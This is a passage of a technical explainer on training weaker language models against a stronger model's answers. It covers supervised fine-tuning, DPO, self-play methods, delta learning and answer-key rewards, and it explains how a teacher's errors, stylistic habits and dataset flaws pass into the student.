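# Training Weaker Models Against a Stronger Model's Answers: How Errors and Biases Pass into Preference Data

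## What it means to train a model against another model's answers

A language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems, which requires a standard for what a good answer looks like. People can supply that standard by writing answers or by judging the model's outputs one at a time. Often developers instead reuse existing answers, from a more capable model or a dataset built for an earlier project, because this is cheaper. The model or dataset that supplies the answers is the *teacher*. The weaker model being trained is the *student*, and its rewards depend on the teacher's answers, including any mistakes in them.

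In an invented example, one problem in a mathematics dataset is to find the probability that a whole number drawn at random from 1 to 100 is a multiple of 2 or of 5. Fifty of the numbers are multiples of 2 and twenty are multiples of 5, but ten are multiples of both, so sixty numbers qualify and the probability is 3/5. The teacher's stored solution adds fifty and twenty without subtracting the ten, and ends with 7/10. The student produces four solutions to the same problem, ending in 3/5, 0.6, 7/10 and 1/2. The first two are right, the third contains the same mistake as the teacher's, and the fourth counts only the even numbers.

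### Three uses of one stored answer

The developer can have the student copy the stored solution. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and *RLSR* (2025) gives the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the tokens (roughly, words) of the stored answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns to each token given those before it. The loss is high where the student assigns a low probability to the teacher's next token. Training lowers the loss until the student tends to write something close to the stored answer, including the 7/10. It does not use the student's own four attempts. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two families of method on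 this point, because SFT learns from given answers while reinforcement learning updates a model from its own outputs.

The developer can instead build a *preference pair*, which is two answers to one question, with the stored solution marked "chosen" and one of the student's answers marked "rejected". No one has to read either answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a simple heuristic in *More is Less* and cite Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset, in which GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers and the smaller LLaMA-13B wrote the rejected ones. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's developers used another version for image-and-text data. They kept their original fine-tuning answers as the chosen ones and had a language model insert errors into copies, which became the rejected ones. In the invented example, if the rejected answer is the one ending in 3/5, the pair ranks a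 wrong answer above a right one.

The remaining way to use the stored solution is to keep only its final answer, "7/10", as the *reference answer*. A *verifier*, which may be a short program or another model, compares the student's final answers with it. The student's solution that ends in 7/10 receives the reward, and the other three receive nothing.

### Agreement and correctness

Preference pairs and answer keys count as verification signals because, unlike copying, they judge what the student wrote. A preference pair marks it as worse than the alternative, and an answer key marks it as right or wrong. But these judgments come from comparing the student's answer with the teacher's, and nobody checks whether the teacher is right.

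The usual vocabulary hides the difference between a correct answer and one that matches a stored label. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) its name. It says the model receives a reward only when its responses are "verifiably correct". For grade-school arithmetic problems, the training procedure extracts the last number from the output and compares it with a stored label. This check fits the report's description when the label is correct.

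*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) writes $y^*(x)$ for the true solution to a question and $\tilde{y}(x)$ for the label in the training set, which may be corrupt. Let $a(y)$ be the final answer in an output $y$. The developer would like to reward outputs for which $a(y) = y^*(x)$, but the verifier rewards outputs for which $a(y) = \tilde{y}(x)$. These are the same outputs if the label is true. If it is false, the verifier rewards outputs that reproduce the false label and gives zero to outputs that reach the truth. Any other wrong answer earns zero under both rules.

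That argument assumes that each problem has one right answer in one recognisable form. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) split the reward into a correct annotation and a reliable test of whether an answer is equivalent to it, either of which can fail separately. They add that a problem may have several valid answers when the annotation records only one, which makes the label correct but incomplete.

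Some developers say plainly that they reward agreement. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) has a model produce a "pseudo-reference" and then rewards "agreement with the pseudo-reference". In the dataset behind *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem. Where the developers could not extract a final answer from the source material, they treated the models' most common answer "as the ground-truth". Agreement among models can be a good guide to the truth, but a label based on it can still be wrong.

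A stored answer also doesn't record how confident the teacher was. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), a statistical study of students that imitate teachers, distinguishes "hard" information, such as a class label, from "soft" information, such as the probabilities behind it. A written answer is hard information, so "7/10" looks the same in the dataset whether the teacher gave it a probability of 99 per cent or 40 per cent.

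Some automatic checks avoid this weakness because they don't use a stored answer that a teacher model could have gotten wrong. For example, about half of the 29,946 RLVR prompts in *Tulu 3* are instructions with an explicit constraint, and a small function tests whether the output satisfies it.

The errors of a verifier have standard names, which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, define as rates. Write $r^*$ for the reward the designer intends and $\tilde{r}$ for the reward the verifier gives:

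$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde{r}=1 \mid r^*=0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde{r}=0 \mid r^*=1)$$

A *false positive* is a reward given to a wrong output, and $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong outputs that get a reward. A *false negative* is a reward withheld from a correct output, and $\rho^-$ is the share of correct outputs that get no reward. Errors of either kind are random if their probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the prompt or output.

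With the key 7/10, the example contains one false positive (the student's 7/10) and two false negatives (3/5 and 0.6). If the key is corrected to 3/5 but the verifier compares text character by character, the false positive disappears, but 0.6 is still marked wrong because "0.6" and "3/5" are different strings. So a wrong key can produce both false positives and false negatives on the same question, while an overly strict comparison against a correct key only withholds rewards from correct answers.

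The designer decides what counts as right. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the designer cares about valid reasoning, a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is also a false positive.

### The mathematics of preference pairs

To train on pairs, developers need a rule that connects "chosen over rejected" with a number for each answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the customary one, the Bradley-Terry model:

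$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Each answer has a score $r$, and the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ depends on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give even odds. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a gap of 3 raises that to 95 per cent.

A *reward model* is a network that learns such scores from a set of pairs. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, its loss is

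$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss is an average over the dataset that penalises the model, whose parameters are $\phi$, wherever it fails to score the chosen answer well above the rejected one. Only the differences between scores matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that adding the same amount to every score for one prompt changes none of the probabilities. A high score therefore means that an answer ranks above others to the same prompt by the standard of whoever or whatever labelled the pairs, not that the answer is true.

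The Bradley-Terry model was designed for noisy judgements, in which the slightly worse of two answers sometimes wins. Labels have no such noise when the teacher's answer is always the chosen one. If some feature separates the teacher's text from the student's in every pair, a reward model can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by scoring that feature and widening the gap between the two scores. That feature may be correctness or length. Zhao makes the related point that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, the pairs may teach broad preferences about format or refusal but little about subtle truthfulness.

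*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) removes the separate reward model. It starts from an older objective, which asks for high reward and charges for drifting away from a frozen copy of the student, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as SFT left it:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from the frozen copy's, and $\beta$ sets the price of movement. This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the frozen copy's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescales by a factor $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues run that solution backwards to express the reward through the model:

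$$r(x,y) = \beta\, g(y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad g(y) = \log\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The quantity $g(y)$ is positive when the model gives the answer $y$ a higher probability than the frozen copy does, and negative when it gives a lower one.

The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

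$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, g_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $g_\theta$ is $g$ computed from the student's current probabilities. Each of the two terms inside the brackets measures how much training has raised an answer's probability above its starting value. Rafailov and colleagues call this the implicit reward. The loss falls as the chosen answer's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected answer's, and each update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down.

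The size of the push varies from pair to pair and is greatest where the implicit rewards rank the two answers in the opposite order to the label. At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero, so every pair has the same weight. Suppose correctly labelled pairs then teach the student to subtract the overlap in counting problems, which raises the implicit reward of the 3/5 solution relative to that of the 7/10 solution. The mislabelled pair now conflicts with what the student has learned, so its weight increases.

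### The mathematics of answer keys

The reward in RLVR is simpler. *Tulu 3* defines it as

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The reward for an output is either a fixed amount $\alpha$ or zero (the Tülu developers set $\alpha$ to 10 after pilot runs). When the check uses an answer key, "correct" on the first line means "matches $\tilde{y}(x)$".

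Training then has to turn these rewards into changes in the student. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of $G$ outputs to the same question and gives each an *advantage*:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The table applies the formula to the student's four solutions. A match earns a reward of 1, and the verifier treats 0.6 as equal to 3/5.

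| Student's final answer | Actually right? | Reward, key 7/10 | Advantage, key 7/10 | Reward, key 3/5 | Advantage, key 3/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/5 | yes | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 0.6 | yes | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 7/10 | no | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1/2 | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

Under the wrong key, training discourages both right solutions as much as the unrelated mistake. It also reinforces the lone match more strongly than it reinforces either right solution under the true key, because advantages are divided by the standard deviation. When a share $p$ of the group matches the key, each match has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which grows as matches become rare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same side effect for questions on which nearly all answers are correct or nearly all are incorrect. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per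 question. With a 0-or-1 reward, a single match among 64 would have an advantage of about 7.9, and each of the other 63 outputs about −0.13. GRPO also clips its updates, so these figures are relative weights, not measures of how far the model moves.

If none of the student's outputs match the key, all rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the student learns nothing from the question. Training against an answer key can therefore reinforce a mistake the student sometimes makes, but it cannot directly introduce one the student never makes. SFT can, because it trains the student on the teacher's text.

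In this basic form of GRPO, every token in an output receives the same advantage. When the 7/10 solution is rewarded, the faulty addition and the phrasing around it become more probable, along with the final answer.

### Three things that can pass to the student

*Factual errors* are false statements or invalid steps in the teacher's answers, such as the missing subtraction. All three uses of a stored answer can pass them on, subject to the restriction just given for answer keys.

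*Stylistic habits* are ways of writing that are neither true nor false. Wang and colleagues note that a model may come to associate length, bullet points, emojis and stock phrases such as "I apologize" with preferred answers. SFT reproduces such habits directly. In preference pairs they become *artefacts*, properties that predict which answer is marked "chosen" without making it better. If the answer key contains only a final answer, the teacher's prose isn't part of the comparison, although a strict verifier can still require the teacher's notation, such as fractions instead of decimals. Prose does affect the comparison when a model compares whole answers. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes such a scheme for open-ended questions, in which various models write candidate reference answers and a reward model scores each new output as worse than, similar to or better than the reference.

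*Flaws of assembly* enter when someone turns answers into a dataset, and they can occur even when the teacher's answers are correct. A script stores an intermediate figure from a correct solution as the final answer. A key lists only one root of an equation that has two. A pairing rule always puts answers from the same *generator*, the model that wrote them, on the chosen side, which turns all of that model's habits into artefacts. A more accurate teacher would have subtracted the ten numbers and stored 3/5, but it would not fix the script, the missing root or the pairing rule.

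## Building preference pairs from a stronger model's answers

To make a preference pair from a good answer, a developer needs a worse answer to the same prompt and a reason to believe it is worse. Any model can write the worse answer. To decide which answer is worse, developers often rely on a general rule, such as that the stored answer is better than whatever the student writes, or that a large model's answer is better than a small model's. They can then label hundreds of thousands of pairs without anyone reading them.

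### Self-play fine-tuning

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, a method for further training a student on an SFT dataset it has already trained on. In each round, the student writes an answer $y'$ to each of a set of prompts from the dataset. The developer pairs $y'$ with the stored answer $y$, always marking $y$ as chosen and $y'$ as rejected, and trains the student on the pairs. The updated student then writes the rejected answers for the next round. The term "self-play" refers to game-playing programs that improve by competing against earlier versions of themselves.

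If $\pi_t$ is the student at the start of round $t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(u) = \log(1+e^{-u})$$

Since $\ell(u) = -\log\sigma(u)$, this is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The frozen copy of the student is now taken at the start of each round, so it changes from round to round.

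Chen and colleagues prove that training has nowhere left to go once the student's distribution of answers equals the dataset's. The reason is fairly simple. If $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, the gap inside $\ell$ averages zero for any student. Because $\ell$ is a convex function, its average over varying gaps cannot fall below $\ell(0)$, and the student attains exactly $\ell(0)$ by not changing. If the two distributions differ, there is some value of $\lambda$ at which the student can still lower the loss. (The proof assumes that the student is flexible enough to reproduce the dataset's distribution.)

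They also work out where an ideal round ends:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Answers that are more common in the dataset than in the student's output become more probable, and the rest become less probable, regardless of whether they are correct. Suppose that on counting problems like the one about multiples of 2 and 5, 20 per cent of the teacher's stored solutions and 10 per cent of the student's fail to account for the overlap, and all the others are right. With $\lambda = 2$, one ideal round raises the student's error rate to about 14 per cent, a second raises it to 17 per cent, and later rounds bring it closer to 20 per cent. Usually, the teacher errs less often than the student, and the same process lowers the student's error rate.

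The experiments started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT on UltraChat200k, a dataset of 200,000 dialogues. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from the same dataset. Over four rounds, the model's average on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with the largest gains in the first two rounds. Further passes of plain SFT over the full dataset added no more than about one point, so contrasting the stored answers with the student's own evidently improves the model more than continuing to copy them. By the second round, SPIN also overtook a model that started from the same checkpoint and trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.

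The SPIN experiments trained a weaker model against a stronger model's answers, although the paper describes the data as "human-annotated" throughout. The stored answers came from UltraChat dialogues, which the paper says were generated with OpenAI's Turbo APIs. The paper also says that a target distribution "generated by humans" puts a ceiling on what the student can reach, but in these experiments the ceiling was that of an OpenAI model.

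One of the paper's examples is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The teacher's stored answer begins with a disclaimer that it lacks access to current data, then names buses. The student's first answer gives exact percentages, with cars highest at 55 per cent. Chen and colleagues think these figures may be invented. After one round, the student's answer also opens with a disclaimer about the latest statistics, gives no percentages, and names public transport. The student has picked up the teacher's caution and stock opening, along with a claim about Southampton that no step of the method checks.

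### Repairs to self-play

SPIN tends to get worse if it runs for too many rounds. A group at Nanjing University and Alibaba, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, trace this to a loss that depends only on the gap between two answers. If the student's answer is word for word the same as the stored one, the two terms cancel and the loss is the same for every possible student, which leaves the student free to drift. Their repair scores each answer separately. The student learns to classify single answers as stored or self-written, a technique that statisticians call noise-contrastive estimation. With equal numbers of both kinds, the loss is

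$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(g(y)) + \log\sigma(-g(y'))\big]$$

where $g$ is the log ratio from the DPO loss, with the student at the start of the round as the frozen copy. When $y$ and $y'$ are identical, this loss is lowest at $g = 0$, so it holds the student in place.

The case of identical texts overstates the problem with SPIN, because two samples from one distribution rarely match word for word, and the fixed-point argument still applies when they differ. *SPACE* also documents a more concrete fault. During SPIN training, the gap in implicit reward between the stored and self-written answers widened as intended, but only because the self-written answers were losing reward faster than the stored ones. Under SPACE's loss, the stored answers gained reward. Starting from Mistral-7B and 50,000 UltraChat answers, five rounds of SPACE raised the average on ten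 benchmarks from 48.42 to 52.43. From the same starting point, SPIN peaked at 49.33 in the third round and finished at 48.57.

Some of the same researchers, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, keep the gaps but add a third answer, $y_0$, which the student wrote before any self-play. Their method, T-SPIN, has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big) + \gamma\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

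The weight $\gamma$ was 0 in the first round and 0.1 afterwards. Once the student's latest answers are as good as the stored ones, the first term provides little training signal, but the second still ranks the latest answers above the original ones. This ranking relies on another unchecked assumption, that later versions of the student write better answers than the first version.

T-SPIN also doesn't use the frozen copy. Under SPIN, an answer's implicit reward measures how much its probability has risen relative to that copy, not how probable it is. In nearly half of the training examples that Wang, Sun and colleagues examined, the answer with the higher reward under SPIN was the one the student was less likely to write.

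On a Zephyr model, five rounds of T-SPIN raised the average over ten benchmarks from 38.56 to 43.47, while SPIN peaked at 41.14 and then fell to 40.62. Nearly nine-tenths of T-SPIN's gain came from two benchmarks. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit constraints such as a word limit, rose from 2.76 to 31.08, and the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, rose from 25.85 to 40.67. The model gained less than one point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so it seems to have learned much more about how to answer than about new facts.

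Neither repair changes the distribution the student is trained to match. *SPACE* proves that its loss is lowest when the student matches the dataset's distribution, and that further training does not move the student away from it. Both papers train on UltraChat and describe its answers as the work of human or expert annotators, but an OpenAI model wrote them. A more stable method therefore makes the student match that model's distribution more reliably, including its mistakes.

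Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, arrived at the same contrast by asking whether a developer can learn a reward model from demonstrations alone, with no rejected answers. They look for the reward under which an optimally trained student would be most likely to produce the stored answers. Solving that problem leads to a comparison between the reward of a stored answer and the reward of one the student has just written, and SPIN is a special case. In one test, they trained students only on the preferred answers from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. These students gave the preferred answers a higher probability than the rejected ones, which were not in their training data, while a student trained with SFT did the opposite.

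### A strong model's answer over a weak one's

Self-play requires the student to write new answers in every round. Taking both answers from other models is simpler. In Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset, the chosen answer always comes from GPT-4 and the rejected one from LLaMA-13B. Developers can use these pairs to train any student. But the pairing rule makes GPT-4's habits spurious signs of a better answer, and the student's own mistakes appear among the rejected answers only if LLaMA-13B makes them too.

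The fixed rejected answers also change where training leads. The calculation behind SPIN's update can be repeated for DPO with a chosen generator $p_c$ and a rejected generator $p_r$ that never change. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible student, it gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y\mid x)}{p_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the chosen generator forgets the overlap in 20 per cent of counting problems and the rejected generator forgets it in 40 per cent. With $\beta = 1$, a student that starts at 10 per cent ends up at about 4 per cent. Under SPIN, using the chosen generator as the teacher would have raised the student's rate towards 20 per cent. With fixed pairs, the student moves in the direction from the rejected generator to the chosen one, and it can move beyond both.

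The same ratio applies to habits unrelated to quality. If the chosen generator uses bullet points in 60 per cent of its answers and the rejected generator in 40 per cent, a student that started at 50 per cent ends at 69 per cent, higher than both generators. Smaller values of $\beta$ enlarge the effects on both quality and style. Real training stops well short of this ideal result, but the example shows why strong-over-weak pairs can improve a student beyond its teacher and also exaggerate the teacher's style.

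NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes two problems with using DPO on pairs of answers that the student didn't write. First, the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers both fell during training, even when the chosen answers were good, so NVIDIA added a small SFT loss on the chosen answers. Second, the labels "chosen" and "rejected" don't show how much better one answer is. DPO keeps widening the gap between the answers' probabilities even when the rejected answer is only slightly worse, and the student unlearns good behaviour. For later rounds, NVIDIA switched to a loss that trains the student toward a gap proportional to the difference between the two answers' reward model scores.

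### Pairs labelled by a judge

The best-known dataset of such scores is *UltraFeedback* (2023), in which GPT-4 scored four completions for each prompt on qualities such as instruction following, truthfulness and helpfulness. For instruction following, a score of 1 means the answer is irrelevant, 3 means it meets some goals or restrictions but neglects others, and 5 means it meets every requirement. Developers then turn the scores into pairs by marking a higher-scoring answer as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected.

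The strong model now judges answers instead of writing them, so an answer from any generator can win. If one model solves the counting problem correctly and a larger one forgets to subtract the overlap, a judge that notices the mistake will label the pair correctly, whereas a rule that prefers the larger model's answer will not. A judge that misses the mistake can still prefer the wrong solution because it is longer or more neatly laid out. The student then learns from the judge's errors in assessing answers, and the developer pays for a strong model to read every answer.

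NVIDIA's developers used several kinds of label in one project. For mathematics problems from the GSM8K and MATH datasets, they compared each answer with the stored solution, choosing one that matched and rejecting one that didn't. Any mistake in the stored solution therefore carries over into the pair. Most other prompts have no objective answer, so at first a language model compared the two candidates twice, with their order swapped, and the developers kept only the pairs where it picked the same answer both times. They later replaced the language model with a reward model. On a set of chat answers that are hard to tell apart, the reward model picked the better one 87 per cent of the time and the language model 54 per cent, which is close to guessing.

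NVIDIA also reports that the teacher's ability did not limit the student's. The student surpassed Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the open model that wrote the first round of training data. But the student was an early version of a 340-billion-parameter model that already outperformed Mixtral's base model, and much of its ability therefore came from pretraining. It remained unclear whether a weak model's answers could improve a student that was already as good as the weak model.

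### Delta learning

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that weak answers can improve a student model as long as they come in pairs. They hypothesize that the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers, the "delta", can be enough to improve the student even when the chosen answer is no better than what the student already writes, and when copying it would do harm.

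In one test, researchers removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained that model on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the same answers, paired with the rejected ones, raised it to 59.0. In another test, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. This raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The effect is small, but the larger model wrote the chosen answers itself, so they could not have been better than what it could already produce.

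The larger experiment simplified the preference data of Tülu 3. Tülu 3's developers had collected answers to 271,000 prompts from strong models, some with around 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the student, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model taken straight after SFT. They had one small model write all the chosen answers and the next smaller model in the same family write all the rejected ones, so model size alone determined the labels. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks, on which the student averaged 57.2 before preference training.

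| Preference data | Chosen generator's own average | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, scored by GPT-4o | several stronger models | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original. Its average score was 0.4 points higher, almost entirely because of AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers. On the other ten benchmarks, the two averages are practically identical.

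The evidence that the chosen answers need not be better than the student's own is stronger for some skills than for others. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1 and the student 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 is what one would expect from a better teacher. The evidence is clearer on IFEval, where the Qwen model scored 64.0 and the student 71.3, yet training raised the student to 78.6. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored more than 11 points below the student on average and still improved it by 2.1 points.

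Always preferring the larger model's answer is a crude rule, since the smaller model sometimes writes the better one. GPT-4o agreed with this size rule on 80.5 per cent of the pairs in the best dataset. That doesn't show that 80.5 per cent of the size labels are right, because GPT-4o also makes mistakes. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65 per cent of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule.

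The formula for fixed pairs suggests why a weak teacher can be enough. A mistake that both generators make equally often has a ratio of one and drops out. This leaves whatever the larger model does more often than the smaller one, which is mostly answering correctly when the models are from the same family. Geng and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple classifier. Their experiment with bold headings shows that students extrapolate formatting in the same way.

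They also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student improved as the gap between the paired models' ratings grew to about 0.55, but wider gaps brought no further gain. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the student's own, better ones added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the generator was stronger than the student, and stronger generators helped more. Still, preference training on the best dataset with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model improved the student more than SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers did.

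Training made the student worse in two pairings, where the 72-billion-parameter model's answers were chosen over the 32-billion model's or the 14-billion model's. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers fell together, as NVIDIA also found. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are far better than anything the student writes, lowering the rejected one's probability suppresses good behaviour. Pairing two excellent teachers may therefore work less well than pairing two mediocre models of different sizes.

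### How Olmo 3 adopted the recipe

The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, used delta learning on a larger scale. For the versions that reason at length before answering, they took chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B, for 200,000 prompts. By then, further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers made the student worse. A judge-labelled dataset would have needed answers from a variety of models, but few open models showed their reasoning. After training on the size-labelled pairs, the 7-billion-parameter student's average on ten benchmarks rose from 70.1 to 72.7 in a single run, although its IFEval score fell by two points.

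This method differs from the one Geng and colleagues tested, in which the chosen answers came from models near or below the student's level. Qwen3 32B is more than four times the size of the smaller Olmo student. The resulting pairs resemble those in orca_dpo_pairs, where a strong teacher wrote the chosen answers and a much weaker model wrote the rejected ones. Olmo's developers filtered out chosen answers that mentioned other AI developers, but left the rejected answers unfiltered because they thought mistakes there might sharpen the contrast. The pairing does not work for every student. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from the same two Qwen3 models improved a 1.5-billion-parameter student by 0.17 points on average, compared with 3.18 for a mixed preference dataset.

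For the Olmo 3 versions that answer directly, the developers combined pairs labelled by model size with pairs labelled by a judge. They first updated the judged data by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and using better generators, but the student did worse than with the older dataset. They concluded that nearly all the answers were now good, so the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. They then included answers from weak models for every prompt and always rejected the worst answer, rather than just a lower-scoring one. After that change the judged pairs helped, and the two kinds of data worked better together than either did alone. The developers also limited the difference in length between the two answers in chat data, because larger models write longer answers and both GPT judges and the size rule tend to favour them.

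More pairs did not always help. On AlpacaEval and a test of logic puzzles, the student's scores peaked at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs labelled by model size and then levelled off or fell, while its scores on competition mathematics were still rising. In SPIN, the rejected answers improve along with the student, so the contrast between chosen and rejected answers fades as the student approaches the teacher. The Olmo developers used a fixed set of rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so the contrast did not fade in this way, and they chose the number of pairs by trial.

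## Scoring a student's answers against a stronger model's reference

Preference pairs compare finished answers, but in reinforcement learning the student keeps writing new outputs, and each one needs a score. A developer who has a stored answer to each prompt can score an output by how well it matches. The strictest rule requires the same final answer. Looser rules reward the same words, a similar meaning, or reasoning that makes the stored answer likely to follow. The loosest rule lets a judge decide, sometimes without a stored answer.

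### Matching the final answer

Let $a(y)$ be the final answer in an output $y$, as before, and let $\tilde{y}$ be the reference. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, distinguish two versions of the rule:

$$r_{\text{exact}} = \mathbf{1}\{a(y) = \tilde{y}\}, \qquad r_{\text{equiv}} = \mathbf{1}\{a(y) \equiv \tilde{y}\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. Only the second version accepts 0.6 for 3/5. Programs such as Math-Verify can test whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, but no comparable set of rules covers answers in law, healthcare or business.

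A weak student may rarely earn a reward under either version, so Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) gave partial credit in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their student, Galactica-125M, a very small model from 2022, answered arithmetic problems by writing short Python programs. A program scored 1 for the right result, 0.1 for running but giving a wrong one, and 0 for crashing or running out of time. After a short round of SFT, the student solved 21.83 per cent of the GSM8K test problems. Reinforcement learning on the 7,356 labelled training problems raised that to 30.48 per cent, while SFT alone levelled off at 25.25 per cent.

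Such gains don't carry over to conversation. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 8,000 mathematics problems with answer keys. Its score on MATH-500, a set of hard problems, rose from 13.0 to 21.5, but its score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 fell from 26.8 to 25.3. When they instead trained the same model on chat prompts with a reward model, its AlpacaEval 2 score reached 46.7. A request for an essay outline has no final answer to extract, so a stored outline is useful as a reference only if the comparison is looser than matching final answers.

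### Matching the words

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tried one of the crudest comparisons available. BLEU is an old measure from machine translation that counts the word sequences an output shares with a reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

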